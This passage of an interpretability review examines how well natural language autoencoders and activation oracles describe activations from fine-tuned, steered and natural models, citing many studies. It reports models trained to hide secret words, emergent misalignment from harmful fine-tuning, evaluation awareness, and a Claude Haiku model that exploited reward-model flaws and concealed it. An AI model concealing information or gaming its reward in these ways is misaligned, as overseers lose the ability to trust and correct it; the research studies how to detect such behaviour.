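Two additions and one subtraction leave one copy of m. If the analogy holds perfectly, the bracket equals the specific part for Iraq, and v is Iraq's natural activation. The combined vectors therefore avoid the problem that made an SAE misread the corrigibility vector. High scores here are evidence that the model's activations have this structure and that the verbalizer still works when the structure is inexact. They are much weaker evidence about the bare difference h(Greece) − h(Athens), which contains no m.

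### Activations from fine-tuned models

Researchers often want to describe what fine-tuning has changed inside a model. Training a new NLA for every fine-tuned version would take a lot of compute, so it matters whether the original model's NLA still works on those versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between versions of Claude but did not study this carefully.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured it on 80 hidden-word models, 20 for each of the four base models. Fine-tuning had taught each one to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever stating it. The researchers ran ten neutral sentences and ten demands for the secret word through each model and compared the NLA's FVE with its FVE on the original model. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each activation:

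shift = ‖h_ft − h_orig‖² / (mean of ‖h_orig − h̄‖²)

Here h_ft and h_orig are the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same token, and h̄ is the original model's mean activation, all computed after rescaling activations to a common norm. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning has moved the activation about as far as activations typically lie from their mean. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE.

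| Base model | Shift, neutral text | Shift, secret-word prompts | FVE change, neutral text | FVE change, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The losses were small for the Gemma models and large for Llama, while Qwen's scores went up. Llama's loss is partly due to larger shifts, but its NLA also lost more per unit of shift (0.28, compared with 0.10 or less for the others). Llama's NLA started from a higher FVE, however, and its score after the loss was still comparable to the Qwen NLA's score on its original model.

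The rise in Qwen's FVE may not reflect better descriptions. The denominator comes from the original model and stays fixed, so the score also rises if fine-tuning makes activations more similar and therefore easier to reconstruct.

Four further light fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, one for a friendlier conversational tone and three on harmful advice, caused no significant change. But the old NLA reconstructed activations from Qwen2.5-Coder so badly that it was useless. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model and was heavily retrained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code.

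A good score here is weak evidence that the NLA detects what fine-tuning changed. Suppose a description captured the original model's activation perfectly and missed the effect of fine-tuning altogether. The reconstruction would then be h_orig, and by the two definitions

FVE = 1 − shift

Such a description would still score between 0.82 and 0.91 on neutral text, where the shifts are between 0.09 and 0.18. To test whether a verbalizer can describe the change itself, we have to remove what the two models have in common.

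### Hidden words in a difference

Blasi Núñez and colleagues next gave the verbalizers the difference between each hidden-word model and its original:

Δ = h_ft − h_orig

Both activations came from the same token of the same prompt. The prompts were 20 harmless requests, such as one for a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse, and none mentioned the secret word. The verbalizer generated four descriptions of each difference, and the researchers counted a hit if any of them contained the word.

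For most of the hidden-word models, the verbalizers identified the secret word from at least one token. They did best on tokens before the user's request, in the fixed text that marks the speakers and in the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." On tokens inside the request, hit rates were mostly below 30%. The best part of the fixed text also differed between models. For Gemma-3-12B, the weakest of the four, nearly all the signal was at the word "a".

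The high rates at these early tokens come from fewer independent tests than they seem to. A language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and those before it, so each model's activations before the user's request are identical across the 20 prompts. Each hidden-word model therefore has a single difference vector at each of these tokens, which was described 20 times. This is why a word turned up there either nearly always or almost never. Using these tokens also has a practical advantage, since nobody has to guess which prompt would bring out the hidden behaviour.

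Some of the hits were false. The researchers checked how often the descriptions for one hidden-word model contained another model's secret word. This was rare for most words, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" kept appearing whatever word the model had been trained to hide. With Qwen, "book" appeared in 40% of the cases where it was the wrong word. The NLA's apparent success on the model that was hiding "book" is therefore weak evidence that it detected the hidden word.

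Counting any of four descriptions as a hit makes such errors more frequent. If a single description contains a word with probability q, and the four are independent, the chance that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − q)⁴

This reaches 40% when q is only about 12%. An investigator who doesn't know the answer would see a book in one description in eight and could easily take it for a clue.

The verbalizers also described the concealment itself, with words such as "hint" and "secret", again mainly before the user's request. Tokens that revealed the secret word tended not to reveal the concealment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that this is because the descriptions are short and the dominant concept leaves no room for the other. If so, a topic's absence from a description is poor evidence that the difference lacks it.

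### Harmful fine-tuning

A secret word is easy to check for because the description either contains it or doesn't. The three models fine-tuned on harmful advice are a harder case. One was trained on risky financial advice, one on bad medical advice and one on encouragement of dangerous sports. Such training sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

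The comparison uses a procedure from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). One language model receives a method's output and writes a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, and another grades the hypothesis from 1 to 5. A hypothesis that roughly names the topic gets a 2. To get a 5, it must name the topic and clearly state that the training was unsafe and may have made the fine-tuned model misaligned.

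Their own method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses the difference between the two models on the first few tokens of unrelated text. It lists the tokens that the difference would make more likely and inserts the difference into an untrained model's prompt. It also steers with the difference, so that the model produces text resembling its fine-tuning data. That last step uses the vector's causal effect, which a verbalizer never sees. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the investigation five times for each method and model:

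| Fine-tuning | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | No access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The last column shows results when the investigator could only send up to five prompts to the two models. Every method that used the differences did better than this, so the NLA's descriptions contained useful information. The ranking of the three methods is less certain, because the oracle's lead over the NLA comes entirely from the financial model. On the other two models, the NLA averages slightly higher (2.5 against 2.4). The two verbalizers also read different layers, 14 for the oracle and 20 for the NLA.

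The NLA's descriptions usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and mentioned the topic only in passing. The label appeared in nearly every description and the topic in only some, so the investigator mistook the label for the main finding. NLAs learn to write such labels from descriptions of ordinary text, where genre is informative, but the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt has no genre unless fine-tuning introduced one.

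Karvonen and colleagues had already tried oracles on differences. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same three kinds of advice and took differences from the first ten tokens of a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" A difference has no text to describe, but the answers still helped the investigator identify the subject of the fine-tuning. The oracle averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as the Activation Difference Lens.

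That score is better than it sounds, because half of the fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary chats, which removed nearly all of the wider misalignment and left the investigator little chance of finding any. Only one of the six models showed a substantial amount, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. The oracle also needed no tuning for the task, whereas Karvonen and colleagues report that adjusting the steering step of the Activation Difference Lens took about 100 trial runs. In its summary of the study, Anthropic counts the result as a large step beyond the oracle's training data but warns that oracles might sometimes make up plausible guesses.

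### How the fine-tuned model was made

All these models learned one narrow thing, which may make the change in their activations unusually easy to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave two small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They installed each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. An oracle then received activation differences from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and an investigator who did not know the quirk tried to identify it from the oracle's answers.

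The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely with the training method. It fell to 10.8% for the method that mixed the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training, which teaches the model which of two replies is better. This method is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice.

The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones, always using a different base model. The average for these new models was 16.3%, and only 5.6% when the quirky model had learned from preference data. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an odd style that leaves its own trace, and that a model trained on another model's ordinary replies doesn't pick up that trace.

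Steering with the differences and reading off the tokens they promote also became less successful on the second-generation models, so part of the decline probably comes from a weaker signal in the differences themselves, not from the oracle. Diluting the fine-tuning data with unrelated text had no consistent effect on the oracle's accuracy, which fell clearly in two of eight comparisons, rose clearly in two and stayed about the same in four.

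Activation differences generally gave better results than the fine-tuned model's activations alone, but computing them requires the original model, which an outside investigator may not have. The hidden-word results of Blasi Núñez and colleagues also come from a single training recipe, so a verbalizer's success rate on those models is a poor guide to its success on a model with an unknown training history.

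### Further training on differences

If differences are unfamiliar to an NLA, training on them should help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried this with the two smallest models. They divided the 20 secret words into six for training, seven for choosing settings and seven for the final test. Only 30% of the training examples were differences from hidden-word models. The rest were word analogies, partly to stop the verbalizer from forgetting what it could already do. The reward was

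r = r_rec + α · b

where r_rec is the usual reconstruction reward and b is 1 if the description contains the right word and 0 otherwise. The main runs used α = 1.

| Model | Correct secret word before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 35.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.9% | 10.0% |

These are averages over the seven test words, none of which was a secret word in training. They are lower than the earlier hit rates partly because each difference now got one description instead of four. With Qwen, the rate for wrong secret words stayed mostly below 2%, so the verbalizer had not just learned to list common nouns. The exception was "snow", which it began to name for several other models, in one case 12.6% of the time. Five of the seven words improved substantially, but the verbalizer still rarely named "flag" and "flame".

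Gemma's small gain is unsurprising given its training data. Its training differences all came from the word "a" in the system prompt, where the activation is the same for every prompt, so the 840 training rows contained only six distinct difference vectors, one for each training word. Qwen's training differences came from two places inside the user's request, and its gains extended to tokens not used in training.

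The results depended heavily on α. At 0.5, the Qwen verbalizer soon mentioned hints or secrets in nearly 100% of its descriptions at almost every token, but the rate at which it mentioned the actual secret words showed little lasting gain. It had learned what the training examples had in common and wrote that for any input. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that used only hidden-word models and checked only for signs of concealment.

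Even in the successful version, Qwen's descriptions mentioned concealment less often after training, by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 at the token with the largest drop. The verbalizer became better at naming secret words, which the bonus rewarded. These experiments did not test whether it would also describe a difference caused by bad medical advice more accurately.

### Why reconstruction scores mislead for differences

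The score that NLAs already have is a poor check on descriptions of differences, although it requires no secret words or graders. We would compute it by giving the description to the reconstructor and comparing the output with the difference. However, the reconstructor learned to output whole activations, including the shared component, which subtraction removes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues name this missing component as the likely reason that differences are unfamiliar to an NLA. Its absence also badly distorts the score, as a short calculation shows.

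Suppose all natural activations are rescaled to length 1 and their mean m has squared length ‖m‖² = 0.8. Their average squared distance from m is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is the denominator of the FVE. Let v be an activation difference, also rescaled to length 1, at right angles to m.

Now suppose the verbalizer describes v perfectly. The reconstructor turns the text into a typical activation whose specific part points exactly along v:

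ĥ = m + √0.2 · v

This has length 1, as it should, because 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Comparing it with v gives

cos(v, ĥ) = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

error = 2(1 − 0.447) ≈ 1.11

FVE = 1 − 1.11/0.2 ≈ −4.5

Here a flawless description has an FVE of −4.5, which on natural activations would mean that the NLA had failed completely. A useless description that led the reconstructor to add some unrelated specific part to m would have a cosine of 0, an error of 2 and an FVE of −9. The FVE still ranks the two descriptions correctly, but its values no longer have their usual meaning.

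The size of the distortion depends on how much of the activation is shared:

| Shared part of squared length | Cosine, perfect description | FVE, perfect description | FVE, useless description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | −0.2 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.45 | −4.5 | −9 |
| 90% | 0.32 | −12.7 | −19 |

Once the shared part exceeds about 46%, even a perfect description gets a negative FVE.

The 80% is illustrative, not measured, and the calculation also makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the difference is exactly at right angles to m, which may not be true of a real difference because fine-tuning can move the average activation. It also assumes that the reconstructor responds to an unusual description with a typical activation, which it may not do. If it had been trained on differences, for example, it could have learned to leave m out.

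The remedy is to remove the mean before comparing:

ĥ − m = √0.2 · v

This points exactly along v, so the cosine is 1, as it should be for a perfect description. If v has a part along m, that part should also be removed, but recorded separately because it shows how fine-tuning changed the shared component. An FVE for differences also needs a new denominator, the variance of the differences around their average. Then 0 again means no better than guessing the average, and a description that would fit every difference from the same model gets no credit.

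Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the FVE only for whole activations and judged differences by the words in the descriptions, so their hit rates don't have this problem. They did use the reconstruction reward in further training, but the problem is smaller there because the method compares eight descriptions of the same vector, and any penalty that all eight share cancels out.

### Averages and activations from other layers

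Bazzani and Mossing found that the effect of averaging on descriptions depends on how many tokens carry the information. In hidden-word models, the word is mostly readable at the start of the assistant's turn, so each widening of the averaging window made the NLA less likely to reveal it. They found the opposite in tasks where a broken tool led Qwen3-8B to make up a record or a citation. Signs of the fabrication were present throughout the made-up passage, and the descriptions revealed it more often as the window grew, until the window was longer than the passage. Averaging over a whole document to save effort would therefore hide facts that are readable at only one token.

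Activations from layers the verbalizer never trained on are natural, but they get less familiar with distance from the training layer, so they can be used to test the verbalizer on gradually less familiar inputs. In an independent reproduction of the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a verbalizer trained on layer 20 described activations from all 28 layers, using 2,000 texts from five sources. The reconstructor rebuilt each activation from its description. One baseline paired each description with the activation of a different text from the same layer, to show how well a general description of the layer would perform.

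From layer 10 to layer 25, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity above 0.50 with the original activations. The shared component could account for some of that similarity, so a retrieval test is more informative. The original was among the ten activations closest to the reconstruction, out of 500 candidates, more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Scores were highest at layer 20 and fell with distance from that layer. At the first two layers and the last, the descriptions did no better than mismatched descriptions. Rescaling the activations to layer 20's typical norm made hardly any difference, so the decline came from their directions.

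The decline was gradual, with no sudden collapse just outside the training layer. But an unfamiliar vector can give a better description than a familiar one if it holds the information more plainly. Bazzani and Mossing trained their basic NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and inserted concepts into the model at layer 12. The verbalizer named the concept more reliably when it received the activation from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. An early layer also revealed the word more reliably for six hidden-word models. The later layers may well have diluted the information or turned it into a prediction about the next word.

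### Steered activations

For that test, Bazzani and Mossing made steering vectors for 58 concepts from contrasting passages. They added one vector at every token of an unrelated web text and had the NLA describe the resulting activations. In the main version, the added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer, which is a large change. A judge decided whether the description mentioned the concept. The score kept rising for most of the NLA's training, even though no training example contained a steered activation.

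The short final phase that rewards true claims about the source text lowered the score, probably because it teaches the verbalizer to keep to what the text supports. A concept that a researcher has inserted is not in the text, so the verbalizer would tend to leave it out, even though a correct description of the altered activation should include it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used much shorter vectors in their test of evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. They steered Claude Opus 4.6 in both directions while it worked through six sets of test problems. Each vector was a tenth as long as a typical activation, but they added one at every layer, so the activation may have changed by more than that by the time the verbalizer read it.

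They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activations. A response counted as aware if a grader found that any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. On all six sets, steering towards awareness raised the share of aware responses and steering away lowered it. This held even for two sets of exam questions on which the model never wrote anything about being tested. The two directions differ only in sign, so a general disturbance from steering can't explain their opposite effects.

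They also re-examined an earlier audit that had steered away from awareness at several strengths across nine sets. Six of the sets showed almost no awareness before steering. On the other three, both the NLA's measure of awareness and the model's written suspicions fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

This is good evidence that a verbalizer can detect a modest steering vector inside a natural activation, but weaker evidence about what the model believes. The vector came from a prompt stating that a test was under way, so it may carry the idea of a test directly into the activation. That idea would then appear in the verbalizer's output whether or not the model had drawn any conclusion from it. Steering also changes what the model writes, so later activations reflect the new text as well as the added vector.

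The size of the effect is hard to interpret too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. The rule that one description in 50 is enough makes the measure very sensitive to small changes. If each description mentions a test with probability q, independently of the others, the response counts as aware with probability

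1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

For q = 0.1% this is about 5%, and for q = 1% it is about 39%. A steering vector that raises the share of descriptions mentioning a test from 0.1% to 1% would therefore appear to change the model's internal state dramatically.

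## Telling a description of the vector from the decoder's own guess

The decoder prior is what a decoder tends to write regardless of its input. If a decoder mentions a test in 1% of its descriptions, it may have detected something in those activations, or the mentions may come from its prior. We could estimate the prior by having the decoder describe many unrelated vectors and counting how often each claim appears.

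How much a claim c tells us about one particular vector then follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of c after reading it = odds of c before × P(c appears | c is true) / P(c appears | c is false)

If the decoder writes c equally often whether or not the vector encodes c, the ratio is 1 and the description is no evidence about c. The word "book" appeared in 40% of the cases where the fine-tuned Qwen models were hiding a different word, so its appearance can raise the odds that "book" is the hidden word by a factor of at most 2.5.

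A confabulation is a specific claim in a description that nothing in the vector supports. Many confabulations come directly from the decoder prior. Others depend on the input, as when a verbalizer detects that a text is about a royal dynasty but names a king the text never mentions.

A decoder can produce a fluent but unfounded description in at least three ways. It can add facts from its own training, supply whatever a question presupposes, or paraphrase the nearby input text as if that were the model's reasoning.

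### How often descriptions of natural activations are wrong

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the error rate of the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the text the target model had read up to the token the vector came from. The judge had to quote the text to call a claim supported or contradicted, and it counted all other claims as unsupported. In a separate test, the judge saw only the description and either answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, or picked the true continuation from ten candidates.

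| NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

So most of the claims have no support in the text, but the descriptions are still informative. For example, one source text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the text is revealing someone's real name, but it gives the name as Kristopher Ellis and then gives two other names. The error rates are probably somewhat too high, because these definitions would count a correct prediction of what comes next as unsupported.

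Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found the same pattern in their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the description named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. They also decoded the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more often true.

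More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. In another retraining on Qwen2.5-7B, the average truth score of the claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. The models and judges differ, so these results may not conflict.

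The descriptions did become more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues compared each description with the description of a closely related text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" for "Alice lent Bob a book". After the warm start, the right description made the correct answer two to three times as probable as the wrong one did. A few hundred training steps later, the factor was between three and eleven.

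Activation oracles have a different weakness, which is that they often give vague answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the released Qwen3 oracles with questions at 77 points in 33 reasoning transcripts, and a judge rated 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. A typical one was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any maths problem. The specific answers were often wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", and on one about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

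All these vectors were natural activations, like those the decoders were trained on. Without evidence to the contrary, a researcher who decodes a steering vector with the same tools should expect specific claims to be wrong at least this often.

### Facts the decoder already knew

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge of the world. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a verbalizer's success comes from that knowledge. In one common benchmark, a verbalizer receives the activations of a model that has just read about the United States, for example, and must answer a question such as what the country's currency is. A verbalizer trained on the *LatentQA* questions got 64% right with Llama-3.1-8B. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and the question, but no activations, also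 got 64%. With a Mistral model, the copy without activations got 68% and the verbalizer got 61%. A high score on this benchmark doesn't show that the verbalizer learned anything from the activations beyond what the text says.

To test whether a verbalizer's answers come from the target model's activations or from its own training, Li and colleagues invented people, giving each a name, country and favourite food. When they fine-tuned only the target model on these people's biographies, the verbalizer answered none of the questions correctly. When they trained only the verbalizer's model on invented biographies, the target's activations couldn't contain the answers, but the verbalizer was right about 27% of the time, averaged over six kinds of question. When they trained both models, it was right about 24% of the time.

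Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the guesses also come from the verbalizer's training, not from the activations. For the rest, the activation most likely supplied the person's name, and the verbalizer supplied everything else from its training.

The verbalizer's complete failure on facts that only the target had learned is harder to interpret. Even with both models trained, a simple classifier fitted directly to the target's activations reached only about 25%, so the activations may hold little of this information in an accessible form.

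The same problem arose in a more practical setting in the oracle study. Qwen3 models have learned about politically censored topics in China but generally don't discuss them, and the researchers hoped to extract this information with an oracle. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and 7 of 9 without. This sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that the oracle didn't need the activations. It is a fine-tuned copy of the same model, so it had already learned the censored facts, and its training seems to have made it more likely to state them.

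### Answers supplied by the question

A decoder can get most of its answer from the question. For example, asking for a patient's name implies that there is a name to report, and a decoder trained always to answer will produce one.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes, each giving a patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and one clinical finding. The verbalizers decoded only Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of each summary. Three of them had been trained on questions and answers. In the paper's own system, the decoder never receives a question. It tries to reconstruct the source text, and a separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction.

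| Decoder | Correct name | Invented name | Correct clinical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| *LatentQA* verbalizer | 9% | 90% | 2% |
| Third question-trained verbalizer | 8% | 87% | 4% |
| Text reconstruction, first version | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| Text reconstruction, final version | 3% | 10% | 12% |

None of the systems could reliably recover the name. The question-trained ones made one up in about nine cases out of ten, while the text-reconstruction system usually left it out. The systems differ both in their training and in whether the decoder receives the question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. But the final version of the reconstruction system identified the patient's sex only 70% of the time, which is no better than answering without any information, while the question-trained verbalizers were almost always right.

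When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles, simple rephrasings of a question changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. They also found the oracles' made-up claims harder to recognise than the NLA's, because an oracle fits them to the question. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a decoder that has detected nothing could still plausibly guess "yes". An NLA that mentions Russian without being asked about it gives better evidence.

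### Text inversion

An oracle can also answer a question about a model's reasoning by recovering the words near the activation and rephrasing them, which is called text inversion. The answer may be true of the text, but we could learn just as much about the model by reading the transcript. Oracles are especially likely to do this because they are trained mostly to predict the tokens around an activation.

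Li and colleagues showed that text inversion could be enough to pass the factual benchmark. They trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama, which answered about 64% of the questions correctly. The trained verbalizer, using activations from the same layer, answered 61% correctly.

The oracle study therefore looked for tasks in which the nearby text doesn't contain the answer. In the first, Qwen3-32B had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number from the activations just before the answer. The oracle repeatedly guessed "10" and "12" for problems whose answers were −8,369, 909 and 138, and even for 1 + 1. These guesses reflect almost entirely the decoder's prior. The researchers did not check whether the correct number ranked high among the oracle's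 other candidates.

In the second task, the oracle had to detect when the user's stated preference had changed the model's answer, even though the model's written reasoning never mentioned the preference. Its AUROC was at most about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but this is an overestimate because the researchers scored it on its own training data.

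The third task kept the words the same and changed the model's situation. The researchers gave the model either a complete puzzle or one that lacked a necessary fact, then inserted the same neutral phrase into its reasoning either way. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions when asked whether information was missing. It reported missing information for 59% of the complete puzzles. The activations on such a phrase might not show that the puzzle is incomplete, and the researchers did not use a classifier to check whether they do.

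Another experiment changed the model's earlier reasoning so that the model would stop and reconsider for a different reason, but kept the text of the decoded tokens the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 the new answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

One result can't come from text inversion. When the researchers steered the model with a pirate vector at a strength of 0.15, its text was nearly identical to the unsteered version, and a language model detected no change in it. The oracle still wrote about the mysteries of the sea and a "cheerful and mischievous" mood. Nothing in the text or the questions suggested the sea, so the steering vector is the most likely source. The test used a single vector, with no random one for comparison, but the result agrees with the evidence that decoders can detect a modest steering vector inside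 a natural activation.

The study's conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that evaluations always include both tasks that text inversion can't solve and a run where the oracle receives no activation. It evaluates the released oracles negatively overall but describes their limitations as fixable.

### Good reconstruction with false claims

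Several experiments show that a description can reconstruct the vector well even when some of its individual claims are false.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA and measured the effect:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Here z is the description and r measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match with an unrelated activation. The original descriptions had an r of 0.84. Replacing a specific claim, such as a name, date or place, with a false alternative lowered r by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims.

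This share is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share is closer to 7%, which is still small.

Changing the whole description has a much larger effect:

| Change to the description | r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
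| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor uses the meaning of the words, but it depends mostly on the gist. The activations seem to hold few of the details. Simple classifiers recovered specific facts from them about a third as well as they recovered the gist. The verbalizer wrote details anyway, and training on reconstruction did little to discourage this.

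Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tried deleting claims instead of changing them. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

A false claim can even be essential to the reconstruction. Dingeto trained small NLAs on made-up stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point between the first three and the last two, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending. In one story, Mia was in the forest with a compass, but the description placed her at the market with a mirror. Its reconstruction score was 0.94.

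| Word in the description | True? | Drop in r when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint (activity) | No | 0.14 |
| shell (ending) | No | 0.00 |

The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which "market" and "mirror" carry information unrelated to markets or mirrors. Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. A separately trained reconstructor still relied on the true words but hardly on the false ones, so it is useful for telling the two apart. The released NLAs don't show an obvious code of this kind. Their descriptions can still be used to reconstruct the vector after paraphrasing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

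The reverse also happens, because reconstruction can fail to reward a true claim. Lek and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Suppose the activation H and the reconstruction u both have length 1, and μ is the average of all the activations that fit a given description. The expected error is

E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2(u · μ)

This is smallest when u points along μ, which gives 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the lowest possible error without a description is 2. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four activations. But the average of left and right is also zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit.

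Flow-NLA addresses this by having the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation. In the example, "horizontal" now helps, because a noisy copy may leave it unclear whether the original pointed right or up. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 71.9% with Flow-NLA and 83.7% with an ordinary NLA trained in the same study for Qwen2.5-7B, and 60.8% and 77.8% respectively for Gemma-3-12B. The descriptions remained about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

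Dingeto proposes training the target model so that chosen facts stay readable in its activations. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, this raised the share of stated words that were true from 6% to 44–46%. The method requires changing the model under study and covers only the facts chosen in advance.

### Starting from false descriptions

One experiment with Qwen2.5-7B changed the guesses used to train the verbalizer in its warm start. When every guess ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer learned to add that sentence to every description. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 200 steps.

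The researchers then asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. After the full training, the NLA that started from these guesses had almost the same reconstruction score as one that started normally (an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70). But only 0.7% of its claims were true, compared with 7.6% for the one that started normally.

Training removes a sentence like the Carthage one, which is the same in every description, because it takes up space and carries no information about the activation. But a false statement can carry information if it varies with the text, and the reconstructor can learn what it stands for. Claude had also kept quoting the final words of each text correctly. These words matter a great deal for reconstruction, so the correct quotes may account for much of its accuracy.

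Reconstruction training therefore tends to remove the crudest form of decoder prior, stock phrases that fit any input. It leaves false claims that vary with the input, which are much harder for a reader to recognise.

### Discoveries that other methods confirmed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims, and testing those themes as hypotheses by other methods. Such tests supported several of their hypotheses.

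An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model would switch to and almost never any other foreign language. A verbalizer that mentioned languages at random would not do this. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

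In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method that traces how SAE features influence the output supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem.

The most ambitious test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the root cause of this behavior without seeing any training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help.

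However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned from the invented documents. Its mention of the Oxford study may have come from its weights instead of the activation, as the invented people did with Li and colleagues' verbalizer. An auditor might not care, because the discovery is useful either way. There is also some evidence that the activations mattered. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the idea of reward-model flaws, and descriptions based only on the verbalizer's weights should depend less on the layer.

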